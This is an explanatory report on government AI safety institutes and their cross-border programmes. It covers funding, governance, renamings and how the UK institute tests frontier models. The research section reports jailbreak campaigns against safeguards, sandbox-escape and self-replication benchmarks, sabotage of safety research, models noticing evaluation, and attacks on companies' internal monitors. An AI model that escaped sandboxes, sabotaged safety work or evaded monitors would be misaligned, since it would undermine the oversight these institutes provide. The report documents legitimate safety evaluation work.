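# Government AI safety research hubs and cross-border AI safety research programmes

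## What government AI safety research hubs are and how they began

A government AI safety research hub is a body that a government founds or funds to study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and test its safety. Many of these hubs are called "AI safety institutes". The United Kingdom and the United States created the first two in November 2023. Japan and Singapore had created theirs by May 2024, and Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia had announced hubs by the end of 2025. Researchers at the two oldest hubs examine the most capable AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. They report their findings to their government, to the companies and, less reliably, to the public. Governments have also linked the hubs through bilateral agreements, shared research money, joint tests and a common scientific report.

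One example of this work is a December 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", a simulation of the IT network of a fictional company with valuable research to steal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in just over five hours without human help, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the older GPT-6 Astra also solved it. Both are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability to date. Zero Energy is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, for instance by making it refuse to plan a break-in. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without safeguards, so the result measures the models' raw skill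 and is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get out of them. The institute called its findings a floor because it suspects the models can do more than they showed. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and a real company might have people watching.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. The US hub does this under agreements with developers. In 2026, its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the hub had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. An example would be a project to detect whether a model pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

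### What separates a hub from its neighbours

Most hubs are not regulators, because they neither make nor enforce rules. When the UK set up its institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The department also defined an evaluation as having no pass mark and setting no condition for release. If UK AISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but it cannot stop the model's release. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network as the hubs but can, under the EU's AI Act, demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and seek fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

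A hub is harder to distinguish from a standards body, because the US hub is part of one: NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry. The hub's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, separates the two roles fairly clearly. The hub works with NIST colleagues who help industry write voluntary standards, and it leads evaluations itself, above all of risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Hubs often take measurements before anyone has agreed on the method that a standards body would write down.

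University centres can look very similar to government hubs. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York announced a centre at Binghamton University where about 80 researchers will test AI systems for safety and security (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). It could loosely be called a hub, because a government founded it and it will run tests. Being at a university does not rule it out, since Singapore's national hub is also part of one. But the New York centre can study only what companies disclose publicly (Engadget, *New York will independently test AI models*), while the UK and US hubs have agreements that let them examine models before release.

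A company's own safety team has better access than any of these because it works beside the people who train the model, but it also works for the firm that earns money from the release. Private evaluation firms are somewhere in between. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted them, but the companies can limit what these firms see or not use them at all, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

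### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 the people who knew most about frontier models worked for the companies that made them. Few outside organisations evaluated the most advanced systems, and most evaluation took place inside the top AI firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded in the UK institute's founding paper that governments could not verify the results. The UK government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that developers should not be "marking their own homework". Developers also had no clear channel for telling the government what they had found, and competition law and concerns about intellectual property kept them from telling one another.

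The department gave two further reasons. First, some tests require knowledge that states guard closely. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which details matter. No private evaluator can fully replace a government in such tests. Second, ministers who do not understand a technology will regulate it badly or too late. Both reasons shaped the mission the department set for the institute, which was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

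The case for expert public testers seems sound, but a hub can check a developer's claims only if the developer gives it access, a limit the founders could see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observed in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 the institute disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test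 latest AI models, minister says*, but he did not list the others.

The original problem also remains. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the pace of AI development. The institute warned that no reliable evidence shows existing methods are sufficient to control substantially more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relied on reporting by Politico. Burnham said the UK would make independent verification of how developers manage risk one of four principles for its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The institute was meant to supply roughly this kind of verification, and Burnham was still asking for it three years after Bletchley. The speed of the Astra models' progress also surprised the institute's staff.

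### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

In 2023 the UK already had a small research team inside government, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce (Center for AI Safety, *National Institutions for AI Safety*). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the team would become a permanent institute, and the technology secretary confirmed the change in a letter to Parliament a week later (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, backed a declaration calling for cooperation on AI risks.

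The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week, following an executive order on AI, and placed it within NIST. When the UK launched its institute, it already had partnerships with the new American institute and with Singapore, so cross-border work began at the same time as the hubs. The summit also produced the plan for a shared report on the science of AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

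Over the next six months, Japan and Singapore set up institutes and the EU created its AI Office, with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. Leaders then met online and in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), they supported the creation of more institutes and of networks between them. The signatories of its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU. They proposed to share information about models "as appropriate", monitor harms and incidents, build evaluations together and make their methods compatible.

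In the document, the leaders expressed only an "ambition" to develop a network, and set no deadline, budget or minimum contribution for it. China, which had joined the Bletchley declaration, did not sign. The UK government said the agreement would bring together publicly backed institutions like its own, but several of the eleven signatories had not yet opened one. Some published counts of hubs may therefore be too high. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, credit ten other countries with organisations like UK AISI, a figure that seems to come from the list of Seoul signatories. The agreement led to a working body later in 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

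### New names in 2025 and 2026

Governments have since renamed both founding hubs and the network that links them, and the US hub has changed its name twice. This report uses the short names in the left column of the table throughout.

| Short name | Official names |
|---|---|
| UK AISI | AI Safety Institute (November 2023 to February 2025); AI Security Institute (since February 2025) |
| US CAISI | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023 to June 2025); Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025 to October 2026); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (since October 2026) |
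| The Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (until December 2025); International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (since December 2025) |

The word "safety" has dropped out of every row. The American hub's mission changed along with its name in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the rebranding as a break with regulation in the guise of national security, and gave the hub the added tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign rules. The second American renaming seems to be only a change in wording. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) covered President Trump's order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".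 The hub's new title followed within weeks of the order.

Names are only a rough guide to the work, though. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's website still listed safeguards, alignment and control among its research aims. Australia named its new hub the "AI Safety Institute" in November 2025, nine months after the UK dropped that name. Canada still uses it for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian AISI), whose own abbreviation is CAISI.

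Oversight of the hubs has also shifted. In July 2026 Burnham dissolved the department that housed UK AISI and put the institute under the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In October the Trump administration planned to move three senior US CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information carried by CNA (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The Associated Press found that by 8 November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. This is in tension with the Seoul statement, in which the US and its partners promised cooperation based on openness, transparency and reciprocity.

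### Four kinds of cross-border work

Bilateral agreements are the most common link between hubs. Most are memorandums of understanding (MoUs), signed statements of intended cooperation that normally have no legal force. For example, under the MoU of 25 May 2026 between the UK and Australia, the two countries' institutes are to exchange information on frontier models, compare evaluation practice and share research findings, and may also exchange staff (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Agreements like this mostly give hubs named partners, regular conversations and perhaps a few staff on loan.

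Some agreements also provide for sharing sensitive information. When the UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, they planned to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, according to the government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Other agreements promise much less. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, commits ministers only to "explore" cooperation between UK AISI and its Norwegian counterpart. British ministers had reported a rush of foreign interest after UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). This interest probably helps to explain why the UK signed so many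 agreements that year.

Shared research funds pool money from several governments, and sometimes from companies and charities, to pay scientists outside the hubs for research that no single hub has the staff to do. UK AISI's Alignment Project had over £27 million by February 2026 and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, with Canadian and Australian public bodies among the backers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, whose models UK AISI tests, contributed £5.6 million.

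In a joint testing exercise, hubs from several countries run agreed evaluations on the same models and compare results. The British and American institutes planned at least one such exercise, on a publicly accessible model, when they signed their MoU in April 2024, as ITPro reported in *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. In July 2025 the Network ran one on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It looked at whether the agents leaked sensitive information and how to test their cyber skills. The scores from these exercises are less useful than what the hubs learn about the tests. If two competent teams get different answers from the same evaluation of the same model, something in the method needs fixing before anyone bases a policy on it.

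Shared scientific assessments involve no new experiments. The one that grew out of the Bletchley summit, now called the International AI Safety Report, summarises existing research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. It makes no policy recommendations, but gives governments a common account of the evidence to argue from. The UK institute housed Bengio's secretariat, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned an advisory panel with representatives from the countries at the summit. The panel's membership would be broader than that of the hubs' own network because it could include China.

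## How a government sets up and pays for a hub

What a hub can offer foreign partners depends on the legal basis, parent body, mandate, money, staff and computing power its government has given it. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in an early study, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. They also reported other analysts' complaints that the institutes specialised too narrowly and might duplicate existing bodies.

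Two years later, the most accurate part of that description is the lack of regulatory power. Governments have since put hubs in universities and public research institutes, and the UK has announced a related laboratory outside government altogether.

### Legal basis

Most governments created their hubs by announcement and without a dedicated law. This is fast: the British institute opened a week after its announcement.

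If a minister sets up a hub by announcement, a minister can later undo it the same way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced his plan to replace the US AI Safety Institute in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The hub's second renaming followed an executive order that, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, applies only to official communications and other non-statutory documents, so a name written into law would probably have survived.

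The American hub has had no legal protection for its name, or for its appointments and publications, which matter more. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the hub in April 2026. In June the administration stopped the hub from publishing its assessments of models.

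Some members of Congress want to establish the hub in law. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would order the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days. The committee's earlier draft called for a study of whether the hub should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, and what authority and funding it should have. A statute would make the hub harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It would do less to protect the hub's findings unless it also specified what the hub must publish and who may dismiss its director.

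The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office its powers over developers, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a national AI safety institute. But legislation takes time, and legislators who set a hub's tasks in law have to guess which ones will still matter in a few years.

### Parent body

**A unit inside a department.** The UK put its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Published descriptions still disagree about its current parent, probably because the fact sheet lists the move under the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which brings together Number 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions. Any page that still names the science department is out of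 date.

A unit inside a government department can brief ministers directly and work with the intelligence agencies, but it is exposed to every reshuffle. The British institute's first parent department lasted only from 2023 to 2026.

**A unit in a standards agency.** The American hub is part of NIST, which has done measurement work for American industry for over a century. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, wrote to House appropriators that NIST was a trusted and impartial leader in technical standards. A new hub can benefit from that reputation. It also shares NIST's budget problems, and its parent department exists to promote economic growth. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving the hub to the Department of Energy, War or State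 for this reason.

**A government can pair its own office with an outside research institute.** The Canadian AISI is part of the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds academics through grants. This lets scientists who would never join the civil service work on the government's questions from their own universities. However, the ministry has less control over the research. It cannot immediately redirect a professor when a new model appears, and academics outside government are harder to brief on secret information.

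**A unit in a public research institute.** South Korea put its hub under the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory, and located it in Seongnam, near Seoul. This gave the hub an employer, laboratories and research administration from the start, but its findings have to pass through more steps to reach a minister than they do in London.

India's electronics ministry consulted companies, Indian Institutes of Technology and civil society groups in October 2024, then chose to work on standards and identify risks rather than regulate. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, uses a hub-and-spoke model that distributes projects among universities and other partners. This suits a country with many languages, because different teams can test models on Indian data that a single central team would struggle to cover. But evaluating frontier models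 requires a few specialists who work closely together, and a small budget spread over many campuses may not pay for such a team at any of them.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission's technology department, has enforcement powers under the AI Act, so it does not need to rely on a company's goodwill. But a company that could be fined for what an evaluator finds has good reason to involve lawyers in their dealings. Britain's institute has a more relaxed relationship with developers, who receive its findings and try to fix the problems.

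On 24 October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as independent, with a scientific advisory committee and enough autonomy to work as fast as a company. The lab will work with the UK's public health, animal health and defence science agencies.

The lab is a borderline case of a hub. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccine and treatment development, so it will mostly use frontier models as tools. UK AISI will still test whether those models could help someone make a weapon. The lab is worth including because it shows what a government chooses when it sets up a new lab after three years of running a hub.

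Japan, Singapore and France used existing bodies. Japan attached its institute to a public agency for information technology and gave it a council, a steering committee and a secretariat with six teams. Singapore renamed a research centre that Nanyang Technological University had hosted since 2022. France coordinated the work of several state bodies without creating a new legal entity.

Australia set up its hub inside its industry department. The government announced the institute in November 2025 under a National AI Plan, about a year after Australia became a founding member of the international network of hubs. Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of UK AISI, had travelled to Australia earlier that year to meet government leaders. The institute's first general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force.

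| Hub | Founded | Parent or host | Money and staff, with date | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Roughly £60–67 million a year (2026 estimate); about 100 staff (May 2026) | None |
| US CAISI | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10–11 million a year, plus a loan (2026); about 30 staff (2026 estimate) | None |
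| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff (2024) | None |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year (2024) | None |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | More than 125 staff (2025) | Documents, evaluations, fines of up to 3% of global turnover |
| Canadian AISI | November 2024 | Industry ministry, with CIFAR | CA$50 million over five years (2024) | None |
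| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff planned (2024) | None |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Electronics ministry, through the IndiaAI Mission | Possible initial budget of ₹200 million (2024 plan) | None |
| France | January 2025 | Secretariat-general for defence and national security, with the economy ministry | Staff of existing state bodies (2025) | None |
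| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years (2025) | None |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | Announced October 2026 | Independent non-profit | £100 million from government; up to £200 million from companies, mostly in kind (2026) | None |

### Mandate

UK AISI has a fairly narrow mandate. A New York Times report from May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, lists its main concerns as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The institute also studies whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour. This narrow focus lets about a hundred people specialise in a few subjects, most of which also interest the security agencies. It also leaves out many other problems, such as bias in software that screens job applications.

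Lutnick changed the American hub's mandate less than his rhetoric suggested. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded in June 2025 that the hub's main role was largely the same. It would still evaluate models, negotiate voluntary agreements with companies, write security guidance, help industry with standards and coordinate with other agencies. The hub also tests foreign models. This is a lot of work for around 30 people, and no statute sets priorities for when they run short of time.

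Australia chose a broader mandate. Ayres and Charlton write in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* that the institute will monitor, test and share information on AI capabilities, risks and harms. Those harms include damage that people already suffer from AI, which voters can recognise more easily than a hypothetical bioweapon. But the institute has only about A$7.5 million a year for all of this, so it is unlikely to match British work on frontier models as well.

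Few governments have given a hub power over developers. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, two members of the House introduced a bill in July 2026, the Frontier Act, that would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Even if Congress passed the bill, the US hub could still only test models, while another body acted on the results. One advantage of this arrangement is that companies are more likely to tell a tester about problems early if it cannot punish them.

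### Money

The best-known comparison of the British and American institutes' funding sets £360 million (about $480 million) against $10 million, a ratio of 48 to 1, but the two figures may not cover the same period. The New York Times reported the £360 million as the British institute's total government backing without naming a period, while the $10 million was the American institute's budget for a single year.

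Two other press reports allow a fairer comparison. The Associated Press put the American hub's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British hub's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Transformer reported about $15 million for the American hub for the year and almost six times as much for the British one, or a little under $90 million. At the New York Times' exchange rate, the two British estimates are £60 million to £67 million a year. So the UK spends six to eight times as much as the US, and £360 million would last five or six years at that rate.

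A multi-year total also fits the official plan. In its 2023 founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, subject to later spending reviews and to the institute showing that it still needed the money. The annual figure above is an estimate from press reports, and a published budget line should replace it wherever one is available.

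In October 2026 the government added £120 million for UK AISI (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) and £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab. It announced the money four days before the annual budget and, as reported, did not say over how many years it would be spent. If the institute received its £120 million in one year, its budget would nearly triple. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year, about half of what the institute seems to have now. Either way, the institute's total backing rises to about £480 million, assuming the earlier total did not include the new money.

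Published figures for the American hub's budget differ. Congress approved $1.85 billion for NIST in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The agreement's explanatory statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to $10,000,000" to the hub. Slides from NIST (2026) in June gave the hub's budget as $11.0 million. Transformer reached $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years.

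The administration asked Congress to more than double the hub's budget, to $28.0 million, in fiscal year 2027. The same request would cut laboratory programmes at NIST, the hub's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed about $1.3 billion for all of NIST, $547 million, or nearly 30%, less than the year before. The hub's director would therefore be competing for money with colleagues who face cuts.

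Separate bills could raise the hub's limit. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million for it, the most that House budget rules then allowed, and a draft of a larger bill proposed $100 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Associated Press noted that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the hub more money and support. In November 2026 the Associated Press still put the hub's budget at $10 million a year.

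The American hub's budget is a normal size, and the British hub's is the outlier. Canada's funding averages CA$10 million a year, Singapore budgeted S$10 million, and South Korea planned for 10 to 20 billion won. At rough exchange rates, each is about US$7 million to US$14 million a year, and Australia's budget is about US$5 million. The American budget looks small because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

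The AI Biosecurity Lab's headline figure of "up to £300 million" combines government funding with support in kind from AI companies. The government is putting in £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits are useful to a laboratory that plans to use these models heavily, but they cannot pay salaries, and their value depends largely on the companies' own prices, so £100 million is the safer figure for comparing budgets.

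### Staff

A testing hub needs people whom AI companies also want to hire. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI staff earn up to £145,000 a year, though many of them had, or could have had, packages worth millions at AI companies. The institute adds a technical allowance to an ordinary civil-service salary, and at the top grade the allowance makes up about half of total pay. This lets it pay far more than the usual civil-service rate without changing the pay scale for other civil servants.

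The institute still pays well below what the companies offer, so it relies on other attractions. Staff can test models from rival companies, sometimes before release, and see their work reach ministers. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to stay for a few years. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. Others have come from universities and British intelligence agencies.

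Short stays keep a hub's knowledge current, but the hub keeps losing people who know how its tests work. Hiring from industry also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Burns, who had a similar connection to Anthropic, lost his job in Washington, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Selling assets can deal with a financial conflict, but it doesn't help when the government has fallen out with a candidate's former employer.

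Salaries account for only part of the British institute's budget. Even if all 100 employees earned £145,000, their pay would total £14.5 million before pension and other employer costs, less than a quarter of the estimated annual budget. The rest can go on computing, outside contractors and research grants. A government that matched the institute's salaries but not the rest of its budget would be unlikely to get the same output.

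### Computing power

A hub needs less computing power than an AI company because it rarely trains large models. When testers examine a company's model over the internet, the company's computers do most of the computing. The British team has attacked a chatbot's safeguards by sending it thousands of automated prompts. This requires a good program and permission to send the prompts, but it doesn't require a supercomputer.

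A hub needs its own computing power to run models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), build simulated networks, alter a model and study the result, or handle material too sensitive to send to a company. When the UK launched its institute in 2023, the government promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public supercomputers. Sharing a network is cheaper than buying one and keeps the hub independent of any developer, but the shared machines may be busy when a new model arrives.

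American lawmakers have looked for computing power elsewhere in government. Some see the Department of Energy as an appealing possible home for the hub because it has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The AI Biosecurity Lab will get much of its computing power directly from OpenAI. This is probably the quickest way to get a lot of it, but it gives OpenAI some influence over what the lab can run.

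### Inside government or outside it

The best argument for keeping a hub inside government is that its findings can reach decision-makers. For some time Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and UK AISI's chief technology officer. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Number 10 published the AI Security Institute's November 2026 warning letter to Burnham the day after it was dated. An outside laboratory could have written the same letter, but it would have been less likely to get an answer from the prime minister.

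A hub in the right department may still have little influence. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The American hub is part of that department and seems to have tested the models days before they went offline, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which officials and business leaders close to the president fought over. The British institute's advantage may therefore have come less from its place in government than from Leung's two jobs. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser, who may not have such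 close ties to the institute.

Critics of the in-house model point to the disruption from government restructuring. When Burnham abolished the science department, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, called the decision "a big mistake". Industry estimates suggested the changes could use up six months. But the same reorganisation gave AI more weight in government. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The institute also moved closer to the prime minister.

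The American hub has had more trouble. After Burns's removal, Chris Fall led it for three months and resigned in July. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the hub's acting director. CNA reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials around April to help manage the hub, and that the three senior staff due to move to the White House would report to those officials. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need for this.

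Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the hub prominence and money, while others fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. The second worry is hard to dismiss while the hub publishes nothing. According to Transformer, developers' reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American hub found. This is weak evidence about the quality of American testing, because companies choose what to include in these reports and the hub may have passed on its findings privately. But outsiders cannot tell whether it did, and a public tester must be able to show its work to be trusted.

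An independent organisation would avoid some of this, because a prime minister cannot move a non-profit between departments and its staff need not worry about each reshuffle. The government could still decline to renew its grant, however. Independence also would not guarantee access to models, which is voluntary in the UK. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the White House asked American companies to hold back new models. That request would restrict a charity's access as much as a government unit's.

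A hub that mainly tests frontier models seems better off inside government, with a statute that protects its leadership and its right to publish. It would keep its access to secrets, and ministers would have to change the law before they could silence it. Independence may suit the AI Biosecurity Lab better, since it uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for disease outbreaks. Up to two-thirds of the lab's announced support comes from those two companies, which is tolerable for that work but would be a problem if the government later asked the lab to judge whether their models are safe.

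## What hubs research and how they test a model

UK AISI publishes more about its tests than the American hub does, so most of what outsiders know about government testing of frontier models comes from UK AISI. Its researchers study how much damage a model could do, how well its safeguards hold, whether it would act against the wishes of the people running it, and how it affects the people who talk to it. They also put a lot of effort into checking whether their measurements are reliable.

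### Research areas

The institute has tested models for dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could help someone do serious harm, since its first technical results in spring 2024. It tests cyber skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and find hidden text. AISI (2024) found that the best models of the time solved more than half of a set for school students but made little progress on a set for university students. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to the summary in appsecadventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). No model had completed any of those before April 2025.

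A set of puzzles stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, so the institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete on its own. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the institute first found this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the institute estimated the doubling time at under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

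Chemical and biological risks are harder to test because testers cannot have a model produce a weapon to see whether it works. UK AISI instead tests some of the steps involved. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures. A model could do well at this and still not enable a beginner to do the work in a real laboratory, so these scores support weaker conclusions than a completed break-in does in a cybersecurity test.

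In October 2026 UK AISI published research on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. The institute found that filtering the training data was an effective and selective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. It also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

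Researchers test safeguards by trying to get past them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported 1.8 million attempts to make 22 anonymised models misbehave, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded, but every model was vulnerable, and a determined attacker can try thousands of times. Safeguards have improved, though. In the trends report, the institute compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the newer model's protections against biological misuse.

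Research on autonomy is about what an AI agent could do without anyone's permission. UK AISI has built one benchmark to test whether agents can copy themselves and another to test whether they can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment where testers run them. In December 2025 the government's summary of the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments. At that time no model in the institute's tests had behaved harmfully or spontaneously, but this was no longer true seven months later.

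Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In April 2026 the institute described how it tests whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. Researchers in the related field of control assume that a model may be untrustworthy and look for ways to limit the damage. The institute's control team has attacked the internal monitoring systems of frontier AI companies to find out what they miss.

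The institute's work on society covers persuasion, fraud and AI's effect on productivity at work. It has also studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and how the wording of a question affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Few of these problems could cause a catastrophe, but they affect far more people than a bioweapon plot would, and testers can study them with volunteers.

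### How the mix differs between hubs

US CAISI has a narrower range, and some of its work is on foreign models. In July 2026, it and the British institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber skills trailed those of the leading closed American models.

Asian hubs give more weight to language and to how people use AI locally. The 2024 *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* from Japan's institute covers fairness, privacy, explainability and data quality as well as misuse. Singapore has led work with other hubs on whether safeguards hold as well in other languages as in English. Developers do much of their safety work in English, which leaves a gap in other languages.

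This division of labour seems sensible, because a small hub in Asia would struggle to get early access to Anthropic's models and testers in London are unlikely to notice a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice in Tamil. The split is not absolute, since the British institute's test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, released in June 2026, covers five languages in text and speech.

### Access by agreement and access by law

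A hub can download and test an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed one. UK AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It signed a new research MoU with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards.

These agreements can give testers more access than ordinary customers get. Testers may receive a model before its release, and as trusted partners they can switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, which lets them measure the model's underlying capabilities.

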